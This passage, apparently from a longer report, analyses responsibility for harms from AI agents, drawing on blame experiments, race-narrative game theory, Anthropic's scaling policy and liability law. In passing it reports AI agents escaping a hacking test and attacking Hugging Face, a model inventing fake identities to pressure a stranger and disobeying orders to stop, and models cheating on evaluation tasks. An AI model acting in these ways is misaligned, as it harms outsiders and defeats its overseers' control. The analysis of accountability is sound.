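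After the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), news reports said that AI agents had "gone rogue" and "escaped". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, calls such language convenient for AI companies, because people seem less responsible if the public thinks the agents acted on their own. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who describes "accountability laundering" and a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating an AI system as human makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility.

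Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, apply the criticism to the official investigations of OpenAI. They argue that what a model does results from human processes and decisions. In their view, an investigator who begins by asking why the agents behaved as they did will soon be discussing how complex and novel AI is, which helps a company accused of negligence because nobody can be expected to guard against something entirely new. Such inquiries therefore "risk building the company's defense for it". Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with the test's design and management's decisions. They describe the incident as a series of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards, and note that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work. Their worry has some basis,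 because METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI's request, studied only the week of the attack, not the decisions that led to it.

But some critics overcorrect. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed also quotes, said Anthropic's agents were "doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Nobody told Claude Mythos 5 to invent fake identities and pressure a stranger, and when AISI's researchers replayed the episode, the model sometimes attacked even after they had told it not to. Human decisions do lie behind everything a model does, but that is true whether the developer was reckless or took every reasonable precaution, so it cannot show that anyone is to blame.

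Investigators also need to describe a machine's behavior to find the human decisions behind it. In Tempe, the NTSB reconstructed second by second how the software had classified Herzberg, and so learned that Uber had not designed it for people who cross outside crosswalks. If investigators had looked only at Uber's management, they might have found the weak supervision but missed the faulty design.

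Such descriptions can also weaken a company's defense. LawAI, a legal research organization, points out that months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The more evidence there is of such behavior, the harder it is for a developer to say that it could not have expected it. The word "misaligned", which Nguyen and colleagues dislike as much as "rogue", can weaken the defense too. *Gone Rogue?*, by the advisory firm Forrester, describes apparent disobedience in earlier tests as the predictable result of flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions, both of which came from people. The word "rogue" instead suggests that the AI is the culprit, which gives readers no reason to look further.

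OpenAI's first statement was more candid than much of the coverage. In the text quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI said that the incident was "driven by a combination of OpenAI models" that it was testing with reduced safeguards. The statement did not identify who had reduced the safeguards or decided that the remaining ones were enough.

### When nobody can be asked

In 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's airport without the right papers, and staff of the airline KLM killed them in an industrial shredder. The staff were following instructions, and the airline was following a government order about animals without papers. The people who wrote the order probably had not foreseen a shipment of hundreds of live squirrels. The economist Dan Davies uses the case in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) to introduce the "accountability sink", an arrangement that moves a decision away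 from anyone who could answer for it. People affected by the decision can complain only to someone who has no power to change it, and their complaints never reach the people who do.

Unlike a moral crumple zone, an accountability sink leaves the public with nobody to blame. AI is well suited to becoming a sink, since a company can let it make thousands of decisions a day and leave the complaints to a help desk. In the housing office example, a tenant who calls about a missing payment may reach a clerk who can see that the program stopped it but cannot explain why or restart it. Such arrangements can serve a good purpose. A fixed rule can protect clerks from threats and bribes, and it keeps a tenant's rent from depending on a clerk's mood. The harm comes when the tenant cannot get past the clerk to someone who can change the rule.

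Davies's sinks can develop without anyone intending them. "Agency laundering", a term the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced in 2019, is closer to a deliberate maneuver. A person launders their agency when they hand a task to a technology or process and let it keep others from demanding an account of what goes wrong. In one of the philosophers' examples, Houston's school district rated teachers using a private company's secret formula, and teachers whose jobs might depend on the scores could not check them.

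Someone who uses an algorithm launders their agency only if they were already responsible for the decision, as a school district is for how it treats its teachers, and the algorithm helps to obscure that responsibility. A district that published the formula, heard appeals and corrected mistakes would be delegating work without obscuring its responsibility for the results. The same conditions apply to an AI company. OpenAI did not launder its agency merely by letting agents run unattended, but it would come close if it answered every question about the test by describing what the agents had decided.

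### What people do when they assign blame

These ways of moving blame work only if other people accept them. Psychologists have studied whether people do, mostly by asking participants to judge invented cases.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and the story did not identify which member had made the mistake. Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far the person, rather than the teammate, was responsible.

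Participants assigned the person more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human. The difference ranged from 7 to about 14 points across the experiments, or from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large. It appeared both when participants judged somebody else and when they imagined themselves in the team. The latter is surprising because people usually avoid blaming themselves when they can blame someone or something else. In the second experiment, the belief that the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind participants thought the AI had did not explain it.

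Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, and they tested only bank loans. A larger limitation here is that participants assigned blame on a slider with a human at one end and a teammate at the other. They could not blame the managers who formed the team or the company that built the AI, so the experiments show only how people divide responsibility between two parties.

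In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical cases where a car kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share the driving, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have for its mistake. Both also made mistakes in Tempe, where the operator was distracted and the software was faulty, and public attention and the law focused on the operator. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with the makers of such cars, although in 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla part of the blame for a fatal crash.

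The results differ when no human works alongside the machine. In eight studies published in 2023, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about companies that had discriminated against women in hiring. Participants felt less moral outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and were less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, apparently because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. Technology workers responded the same way, though they may know better than most that people build and choose the algorithms. Participants also gave companies less credit when an algorithm made their hiring fairer.

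In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves. Among those who told a machine how to report for them, about 75% were honest if they had to write explicit rules, but no more than 16% were if they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit. The dial let people cheat without saying that they wanted to. Köbis and colleagues also found that human agents often refused to carry out plainly dishonest instructions, while language models usually complied.

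| Experiment | Situation | Effect of involving a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human shares a task with a teammate, and nobody knows who erred | The human gets more responsibility |
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine drivers both make mistakes | The machine gets less blame |
| Bigman and colleagues | An algorithm or a person discriminates for a company | People are less outraged, and the company gets less blame |
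| Köbis and colleagues | People report their own results for money, directly or through a machine | People cheat more |

Machines made people blame humans more in the first two experiments and less in the third, but the studies asked about different parties. The employee and the driver were in the scene, so participants who thought of the machine as constrained or blameless could blame them instead. In the hiring case, the humans who had chosen the algorithm were not in the scene, so participants had no prejudiced manager to picture and were less angry at anyone. Outrage also depends heavily on motives, whereas a question about dividing responsibility may lead people to think about who had a choice. The die-rolling experiments measured conduct instead of blame, and suggest that delegation also makes it easier for people to excuse themselves.

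None of the three results about blame suggests that the people who made the important decisions are likely to be held to account for them. Attention goes to the operator if there is one and fades otherwise. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* are more encouraging, since participants did hold the developer causally responsible, but they had been told about the developer and what it had done. People may be quite willing to blame a company once someone tells them about its decisions.

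Whom people blame is weak evidence of who deserves the blame. The participants in the bank experiments knew nothing that distinguished the two teammates, so they gave the human extra responsibility because of an assumption about AI, not because of anything the human had done. A woman loses the same job whether a biased algorithm or a bigoted manager turns her away. Nobody may have acted from malice when the algorithm rejects her, but that doesn't excuse a company that never checked the algorithm's results.

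Vallor and Vierkant hold that blaming people is justified partly because it helps make them more responsible. A defender of ordinary judgment might use this view to argue that how people react does matter to ethics. But if the view is right, it gives the public a reason to change how it reacts, since a company that expects less anger over an algorithm's discrimination than over a manager's has less reason to look for discrimination by its algorithms.

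## Whether competition excuses AI developers

OpenAI's executives reportedly prioritized the release schedule over a warning about monitoring. Release dates matter to an AI company largely because its rivals are releasing systems too. So an executive who doesn't blame an operator, a user or a machine can still say that competition forced the decision.

This defense relies on the race narrative, the account on which rivals will build powerful AI anyway, so that no developer can afford to stop or slow down. The narrative combines four claims:

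| Claim | What it implies if true | Excuse or justification? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is inevitable | Nobody could have prevented it | Excuse: the company lacked control |
| Someone else would build it | The company's choice made no difference | Either: people use it to deny that building was wrong or to ask for less blame |
| Rivals leave us no choice | The company acted under pressure | Excuse: the alternatives were too costly |
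| It is better that we build it than they | Building prevents a worse outcome | Justification: building was right |

A company that says it had "no choice" is admitting that it did something regrettable, so it should welcome anything that would relieve the pressure. If it says "better us" instead, it is denying that it did wrong, and it should be able to show that it is safer than its rivals. The two defenses also conflict, because "better us" assumes that it matters a great deal who builds AI, and it cannot matter if AI will turn out the same whatever anyone does.

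### "AI is inevitable"

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was one of the best-known critics of this idea. In a 1972 article quoted in Real Life's *Fair Warning*, he described the typical essay on computers and society. It praises what computers have done, admits to some dangers such as the loss of privacy, promises that technology will fix them, and asks for more money for computer research. It never suggests building less. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that a belief in inevitability soothes people's consciences because they stop feeling responsible for what they build.

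*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found the same belief in six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, compared AI to a gold rush and said of proposals to pause its development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

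Leach notes that industry witnesses also described AI as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. If regulation could stall AI, people can slow it down. The witnesses could reply that American rules would stall AI only in America while other countries carried on. They may be right, but this is a claim about rivals, and in making it they would concede that what happens depends on people's decisions.

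The study is one critic's reading of selected testimony and does not count how often each idea came up. It is good evidence that senators repeated the industry's language, but weaker evidence that the language changed what they did.

Dally was right about algorithms already published, because nobody can take them back. But only a few companies have the chips, electricity and money to train a new leading model. On a Carnegie Council podcast in 2026, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, said that people build AI and so can build it differently or not at all. She complained that people treat it like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change.

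A company controls its own decisions, and those are what anyone would blame it for, even if it has almost no control over the combined decisions of its competitors. Even if powerful AI was bound to arrive eventually, OpenAI did not have to restart a particular hacking test in July without finding out how the agents had caused an outage. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 show that a leading company can stop work for a while and remain a leading company.

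### "Someone else would build it"

In a 1985 interview, Weizenbaum called this reasoning absurd and compared it to a man saying that women are raped every day, so if he doesn't do it, someone else will. The comparison shows that the replaceability argument cannot excuse everything, but the man's premise is false. If he holds back, there will be one fewer victim, whereas an AI company may be right that a rival would take its place. A closer comparison is a hired killer whose client has a second gunman waiting. The killer is still a murderer, even though the victim would have died anyway. Frankfurt's example of Jones supports the same conclusion, since Jones was to blame for his act even though a bystander stood ready to make him do it.

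The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is more tempting when the work is legal, as building AI is and murder is not, and when someone with fewer scruples wants the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, a chemist with small children, badly needs work. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue without George, and that the man who would otherwise get the post would pursue it with more enthusiasm.

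If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive a little later. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, even though refusing makes the outcome slightly worse. He thought that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others will do if they refuse, and that George's opposition to such weapons is part of who he is.

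The example doesn't show that George would deserve blame for accepting the job. He has a family to support, and he would probably slow the research down. But he could no longer use the second reason if he turned out to be as enthusiastic as the other man. Similarly, an AI company that enters the field because others are reckless loses that defense if it starts to behave like them.

Jonathan Glover attacked a related excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It." He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later, they spread the harm thinly, like Parfit's torturers, by each taking one bean from every bowl, and the villagers go just as hungry. Glover counted each bandit as doing a fraction of the harm, even when that fraction is too small to notice.

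Counting fractions answers the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter, but not the excuse that someone else would make the same contribution. If an extra bandit is waiting to replace anyone who stays at home, the villagers will lose the same number of beans whatever any one bandit decides. Someone who judges acts only by their results would then have to find a reason to stay at home in the side effects, such as the chance that one refusal encourages others.

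Side effects are likely to be much larger in AI than among the bandits. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, so the others would notice if one withdrew. A rival might take months to fill the gap, which would give researchers and governments more time to prepare. Or it might fill the gap quickly by hiring the staff and buying the chips that the first company gave up. A company that defends its work by saying a rival would take its place should have some evidence about which of these would happen.

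The argument that a rival would have built a powerful model anyway also usually doesn't address the wrong at issue, which tends to be more specific. If OpenAI had withdrawn from AI, another company might well have built agents that could hack, but it doesn't follow that the other company would have let them run for weeks after a team had seen them on the internet. Thompson's objection to the same excuse from employees also applies to companies, because accepting the excuse from them would leave nobody to blame in a whole industry.

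### "Rivals leave us no choice"

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, use game theory to analyze this claim. They imagine two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners to go faster, and ask when a company that cares only about its own payoff would choose to develop it responsibly.

Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the company's own payoff first in each pair and its rival's second:

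| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is careful, the company gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the company gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

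A small change produces a different game, the stag hunt. It is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each may be tempted to chase a hare instead.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company rushes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the company does best by being careful if its rival is careful, and by rushing if its rival rushes. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, the company's expected payoff is 4*p* if it is careful and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, if it rushes. Being careful is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 3*p* for being careful and 3*p* + 1 for rushing, so rushing is better however much the company trusts its rival to be careful.

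A company in a stag hunt would prefer to be careful if it could trust its rival to be careful too, so it has a good excuse for rushing only if it has tried to find out whether the rival can be trusted. It could ask, publish its own safety commitments, or offer to let an outside inspector check its tests if the rival does the same. A company that has done none of this is rushing on a guess, and it may be to blame for not knowing what the rival would do.

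The prisoner's dilemma looks like a better excuse only because its payoff table includes the companies' gains and losses but leaves out everyone else's. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river because treating it would raise costs above competitors' could draw the same table. Askell and colleagues warn that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, because they don't bear it themselves. How far pressure excuses a company depends on how much danger it imposed on others and how much it stood to lose, which the table leaves unclear, since a payoff of 0 could represent bankruptcy or six months in second place.

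Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can also try to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator imposed a penalty worth 2 on any company that rushed. A lone rusher would then get 2 instead of 4, and if both rushed, each would get −1. Each company would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did (3 against 2 if the rival was careful, 0 against −1 if it was not), so both would get the 3 that neither could secure alone. A company that believes it is trapped has a selfish reason to want such a rule. If it lobbies against one, it either doesn't believe it is trapped or thinks it has a good chance of winning.

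Askell and colleagues think that other industries have avoided this problem. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for them. Agreements within an industry can work too. The American nuclear industry set up an organization to inspect its own plants, and observers generally rate it more highly than a similar program in the chemical industry, probably in part because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear program and impose penalties.

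The tables also make the situation look worse than it is by treating it as a single decision. AI companies release model after model, so each can respond to what the others did last time. A company that is careful now may build trust, and one that rushes may provoke its rivals into rushing too. If AI progress became so fast that one release decided the outcome, this reason for caution would disappear.

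#### Which game are AI companies playing?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time magazine in 2023 that AI differs from a normal arms race because the winner might be the AI itself. A company that gets ahead by rushing may build something it cannot control and so gain nothing. If that danger is large enough, the lone rusher's payoff of 4 in the first table falls below 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

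*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes how people behave from what is in their interest. Several cities may be racing to drag wooden horses through their gates and get the treasure first, without knowing whether the horses are full of enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing it is a poor reason to join in. Grace does not show that racing to build AI would harm the companies that do it. But a company's excuse that competition forced it to rush works only if rushing was in its interest, and the fact that its competitors were rushing too does not show that it was.

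The companies' own statements now suggest that their competition is closer to a stag hunt, in which each company would be better off slowing down if the others did too. On September 12, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for AI development to slow down. Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). He wanted a coordinated slowdown to give people time to understand the risks, according to *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

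A company that planned to rush while its rivals held back would also have a reason to call for a slowdown, so these statements are weak evidence of what anyone will do. According to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting the agreement into practice is harder. Still, the statements weaken the excuse of competition. Before September, an executive might have said that there was no point in approaching rivals who would never consider slowing down. Now an executive can say at most that there is no reliable way to check whether rivals have slowed down, which is a reason to help create one.

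### "It is better that we build it"

A company that expects somebody to build dangerous AI may think it would do so more safely than other developers would. This is the most respectable of the four claims because its reason for building concerns other people's welfare. Outsiders can also examine the claim's predictions.

Suppose a company would cause a disaster with probability 4% if it builds an AI system. If it stays out, a more careless rival may take its place, and that rival would cause a disaster with probability 8%. If *r* is the chance that the rival steps in, the risk from staying out is *r* × 8%. Building lowers the risk only if this is more than 4%, so *r* must be more than one half even though the company is twice as safe as the rival.

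This calculation assumes the company's presence keeps the rival out. But the rival may build anyway, and may hurry because it now has a competitor. Suppose that if the company builds, there is a 50% chance the rival builds too, and that haste raises the rival's risk from 8% to 10%. The rival's overall chance of causing a disaster is then 5%, and the company's is 4%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.96 × 0.95), or 8.8%.

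| Situation | Risk if the company builds | Risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of being replaced | 4% | 2% |
| 50% chance of being replaced | 4% | 4% |
| 90% chance of being replaced | 4% | 7.2% |
| Certain to be replaced, but building spurs the rival on | 8.8% | 8% |

In the last row, building makes the world more dangerous even though the company is safer than its rival and the rival would certainly have replaced it. The numbers are invented, and building would make the world safer under others. For instance, a safe company might develop precautions that its rivals copy, which would lower their risk instead of raising it. But a company that mentions only the 4% and the 8% has left out the figures that determine whether building makes the world safer.

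Those two figures are also suspect when they come from the company itself. In Time, Grace compares AI developers to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. Bob presumably thinks the same about him. If two companies each put their own risk at 4% and the other's at 8%, at least one of them is wrong, and neither is well placed to judge which. An independent review of both companies' safety work would be much better evidence.

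The "better us" argument also depends on the company keeping its risk at 4%, so it cannot justify carelessness. A company that cuts back on testing to compete may raise its risk to 6%. Building would then make sense only if there were a 75% chance that the rival would build the system in its place, even if the company's presence kept the rival out. At 8%, the company would be no safer than the rival, and the argument would no longer justify building.

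### Whether there is a race with China

A developer's chance of being replaced by a rival depends on who the rivals are and what they want. American companies and politicians often point to China. In 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

Some people think the first country or company to build AI that can improve itself will pull away from everyone else, and could then disable its opponents' defenses with little loss to itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". It quotes Amodei's view that democracies need better models than China's if they want to prevail, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a lead of months might be decisive and that China would be a formidable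 adversary. Its evidence that others are pursuing advanced AI includes a report that the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has made human-level AI its primary objective.

Aschenbrenner makes a national version of the "better us" argument. He thought that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that China might attack before it lost the race, and that an American government that won might not care much about safety. They add that a monopoly could help a dictator take power in America.

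Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that such a race exists. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues partly agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. But they warn that China may start racing if Americans keep saying that it already is.

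Abiri argues that even if the rivalry is real, cutting regulation would not help win it, because a lead in AI doesn't last. By his figures, published in 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies innovate, and that removing safeguards makes a country less secure by spreading dangerous abilities to its enemies.

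The shrinking gap supports Abiri's point that sacrificing safety brings only a brief advantage, but it also shows that Chinese developers are serious competitors. Someone who holds the dominance doctrine could also argue that a brief advantage is enough if it comes at the right time. So commercial rivalry with China is real, but the case for a race between governments to build superintelligence is much weaker, at least on the public evidence Rendall and colleagues discuss.

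A developer's blame depends more on what it had good reason to believe than on what the Chinese government secretly intends. An engineer who honestly accepts what her government and employer say about China has a better excuse than an executive who exaggerates the threat to avoid regulation. As with the driver with epilepsy, any pressure the executive's company later feels comes partly from an earlier choice. Most release dates are also poor evidence of a struggle between nations. If an American company is hurrying to beat another American company, the same legislature could slow both down at once.

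### Anthropic's account of its own policy

Anthropic has explained its reasoning about competitors in unusual detail. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

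In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier approach to safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw little sense in Anthropic binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world more dangerous.

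Anthropic (2026) attributed the change not only to competition but also to inconclusive tests of how dangerous a model was and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the safeguards that later models might need were probably beyond any single company. For example, the research organization RAND had found that the highest level of security against theft by leading states was "currently not possible." It is fair not to blame a company for failing to do the impossible, but a company that cannot make a model secure can still decide not to build it.

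Anthropic did not abandon every promise to wait. The policy lists three situations involving competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It is about to build a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
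| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic publicly offers to be careful if other developers are, which gives them a reason to be careful too. This is roughly how a sensible player would behave in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate. Anthropic has some evidence that this approach can work. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that it introduced the safeguards its models have needed so far at reasonable cost.

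In the situation that matters most, when a competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic judges whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are safe, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Because its first two commitments apply only when there is clear or strong evidence, it can continue when it is uncertain. A company with a commercial interest in continuing should not be the only judge of whether those conditions are met.

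*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a better answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise than to the charge that it lowered its standard. Anyone who was reassured by the old pledge to pause now has less reason to be.

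The July policy also says that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen". Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but it also limits the excuse, because a company that expects a danger can justify preparing for it but not the harm it causes before the danger arrives. For example, no competitor stopped Anthropic or its testing partner from checking the internet connection through which Claude models broke into real systems.

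### What competition can excuse

Competition is a reasonable partial excuse for a company that left out a precaution if taking it would have meant losing its place in the field, its rivals were likely to leave it out too, and the company had seriously tried to get them to agree. A small company may find this easier to show than the leader, which has more time to spare. Even then, competition excuses only the danger that it made hard to avoid. If the danger to outsiders was grave enough, the company should have accepted losing its place, just as an engineer should sometimes accept losing a job.

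Many precautions would come nowhere near ruining a developer. Stopping OpenAI's evaluation on June 27 to ask a few questions might have delayed it by a few days. Better monitoring would have been more expensive, but OpenAI has not shown that the expense would have let a rival overtake the company. To be excused, executives who put the schedule first would need to show that a delay would have been ruinous and that they weighed this against the danger to outsiders.

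A company under competitive pressure also has a duty not to add to the pressure on others. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can each cite the other's haste to excuse their own. A company that wants to use this excuse should support rules that would bind both it and its competitors, and should describe those competitors accurately. Some agreements between companies might break competition law, which is a reason to involve the government early.

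Competition also hardly affects a company's duty to warn others about a failure. A company can describe how its agents escaped without revealing how it trained them, and the warning may prevent another escape at a competitor or a government institute. Rivals don't force the company to keep quiet, though doing so might protect its reputation for a while.

Whatever excuse a company has, it still owes something to the people it harmed. Hugging Face did not enter the race between OpenAI and its competitors, and gained nothing when OpenAI kept to its schedule. If OpenAI took a risk to protect its own position, it is fair for OpenAI to bear the resulting losses, even if every rival would have taken the same risk.

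## Lawsuits and liability rules

After a harm, a court can order a company to pay, order it to change what it does or, in a criminal case, punish it. The court can do any of these without settling who deserves moral blame. A person whose files an AI agent destroyed may mainly want compensation, and some legal rules provide it whether or not anyone was at fault. Different rules address different moral problems, so a company may have to pay without being guilty, or win in court despite having behaved badly.

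### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

When California legislators were considering AB 316, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a draft, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won by blaming the AI itself. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Supporters of the bill did not want victims to wait years while companies tested the argument in court. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter asking the governor to sign the bill, compares AI developers to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame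 to the dog. It adds that an AI system has no insurance or bank account, so victims who could blame only the AI would get nothing.

The draft contained only the ban. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would use it to exclude all evidence about what an AI system had done. The final law has a section (c), which allows any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, the law would sort OpenAI's possible arguments like this:

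| Argument | Allowed? | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| The agents did it on their own | No | None |
| The attack did not cause this loss | Yes | Records of what the agents took or damaged |
| Nobody could have foreseen such an attack | Yes | What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June |
| Hugging Face was careless too | Yes | The state of Hugging Face's security |

AB 316 answers only part of Matthias's argument. It prevents a company from defending itself solely on the ground that the machine acted autonomously, which removes a false responsibility gap for careless developers. But a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer who foresaw a danger and took every reasonable precaution without preventing the harm can also still defeat a negligence claim, leaving the victim to bear the loss. These true responsibility gaps remain. The California Initiative for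 Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make plaintiffs' cases any easier to prove.

Judges will have to distinguish the banned defense, that the model acted autonomously, from the permitted defense that the company had no reason to expect what happened. Both may describe the same event. A sensible test is whether the company offers evidence about its own conduct, such as which dangers it tested for and what it found. If it argues only that its model acted independently, it is making the banned defense, however it words the argument.

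### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Negligence is the legal rule closest to ordinary blame, since it depends on a failure to take reasonable care. It also eases the problem of many hands, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, and a claimant can often sue the company without working out which employee should pay. In the housing office example, where four careful employees together caused a disaster, the tenants could argue that the software company itself was negligent because it had assigned nobody to compare known faults with customers' files.

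A negligence claim fails if the company was careful, or if the claimant cannot prove it was careless. The evidence is usually in the company's own records.

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A demolition firm that takes every precaution must still pay if flying rock breaks a neighbor's window. Holding the firm liable doesn't require thinking it did wrong. It is fairer for the firm to bear the loss because it chose to do something dangerous and makes money from it, while the neighbor had no say and gains nothing. This reasoning is a good answer to the complaint that Hugging Face bore the losses from a race it had never entered.

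Strict liability also affects decisions that negligence law rarely reaches. A hacking test might have a 1% chance of doing $50 million of damage to outsiders, even with every precaution a court would require. The expected damage is $500,000. A company that has taken those precautions can ignore that figure under a negligence rule, but strict liability makes it part of the cost of the test, so the company has a reason to look for new precautions or to ask whether the test is worth running.

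Product liability lies between the two. The claimant must show that a product was defective, but not that a particular person was careless. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI uses the common tests, alleging that ChatGPT is defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. Tom, the care-home resident whose arms a robot wrenched, could use the same tests without having to find out who had failed to limit the robot's force.

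Product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. Deciding whether a safer design was possible involves considering what the makers could reasonably have done, which is also part of the reasoning in negligence cases.

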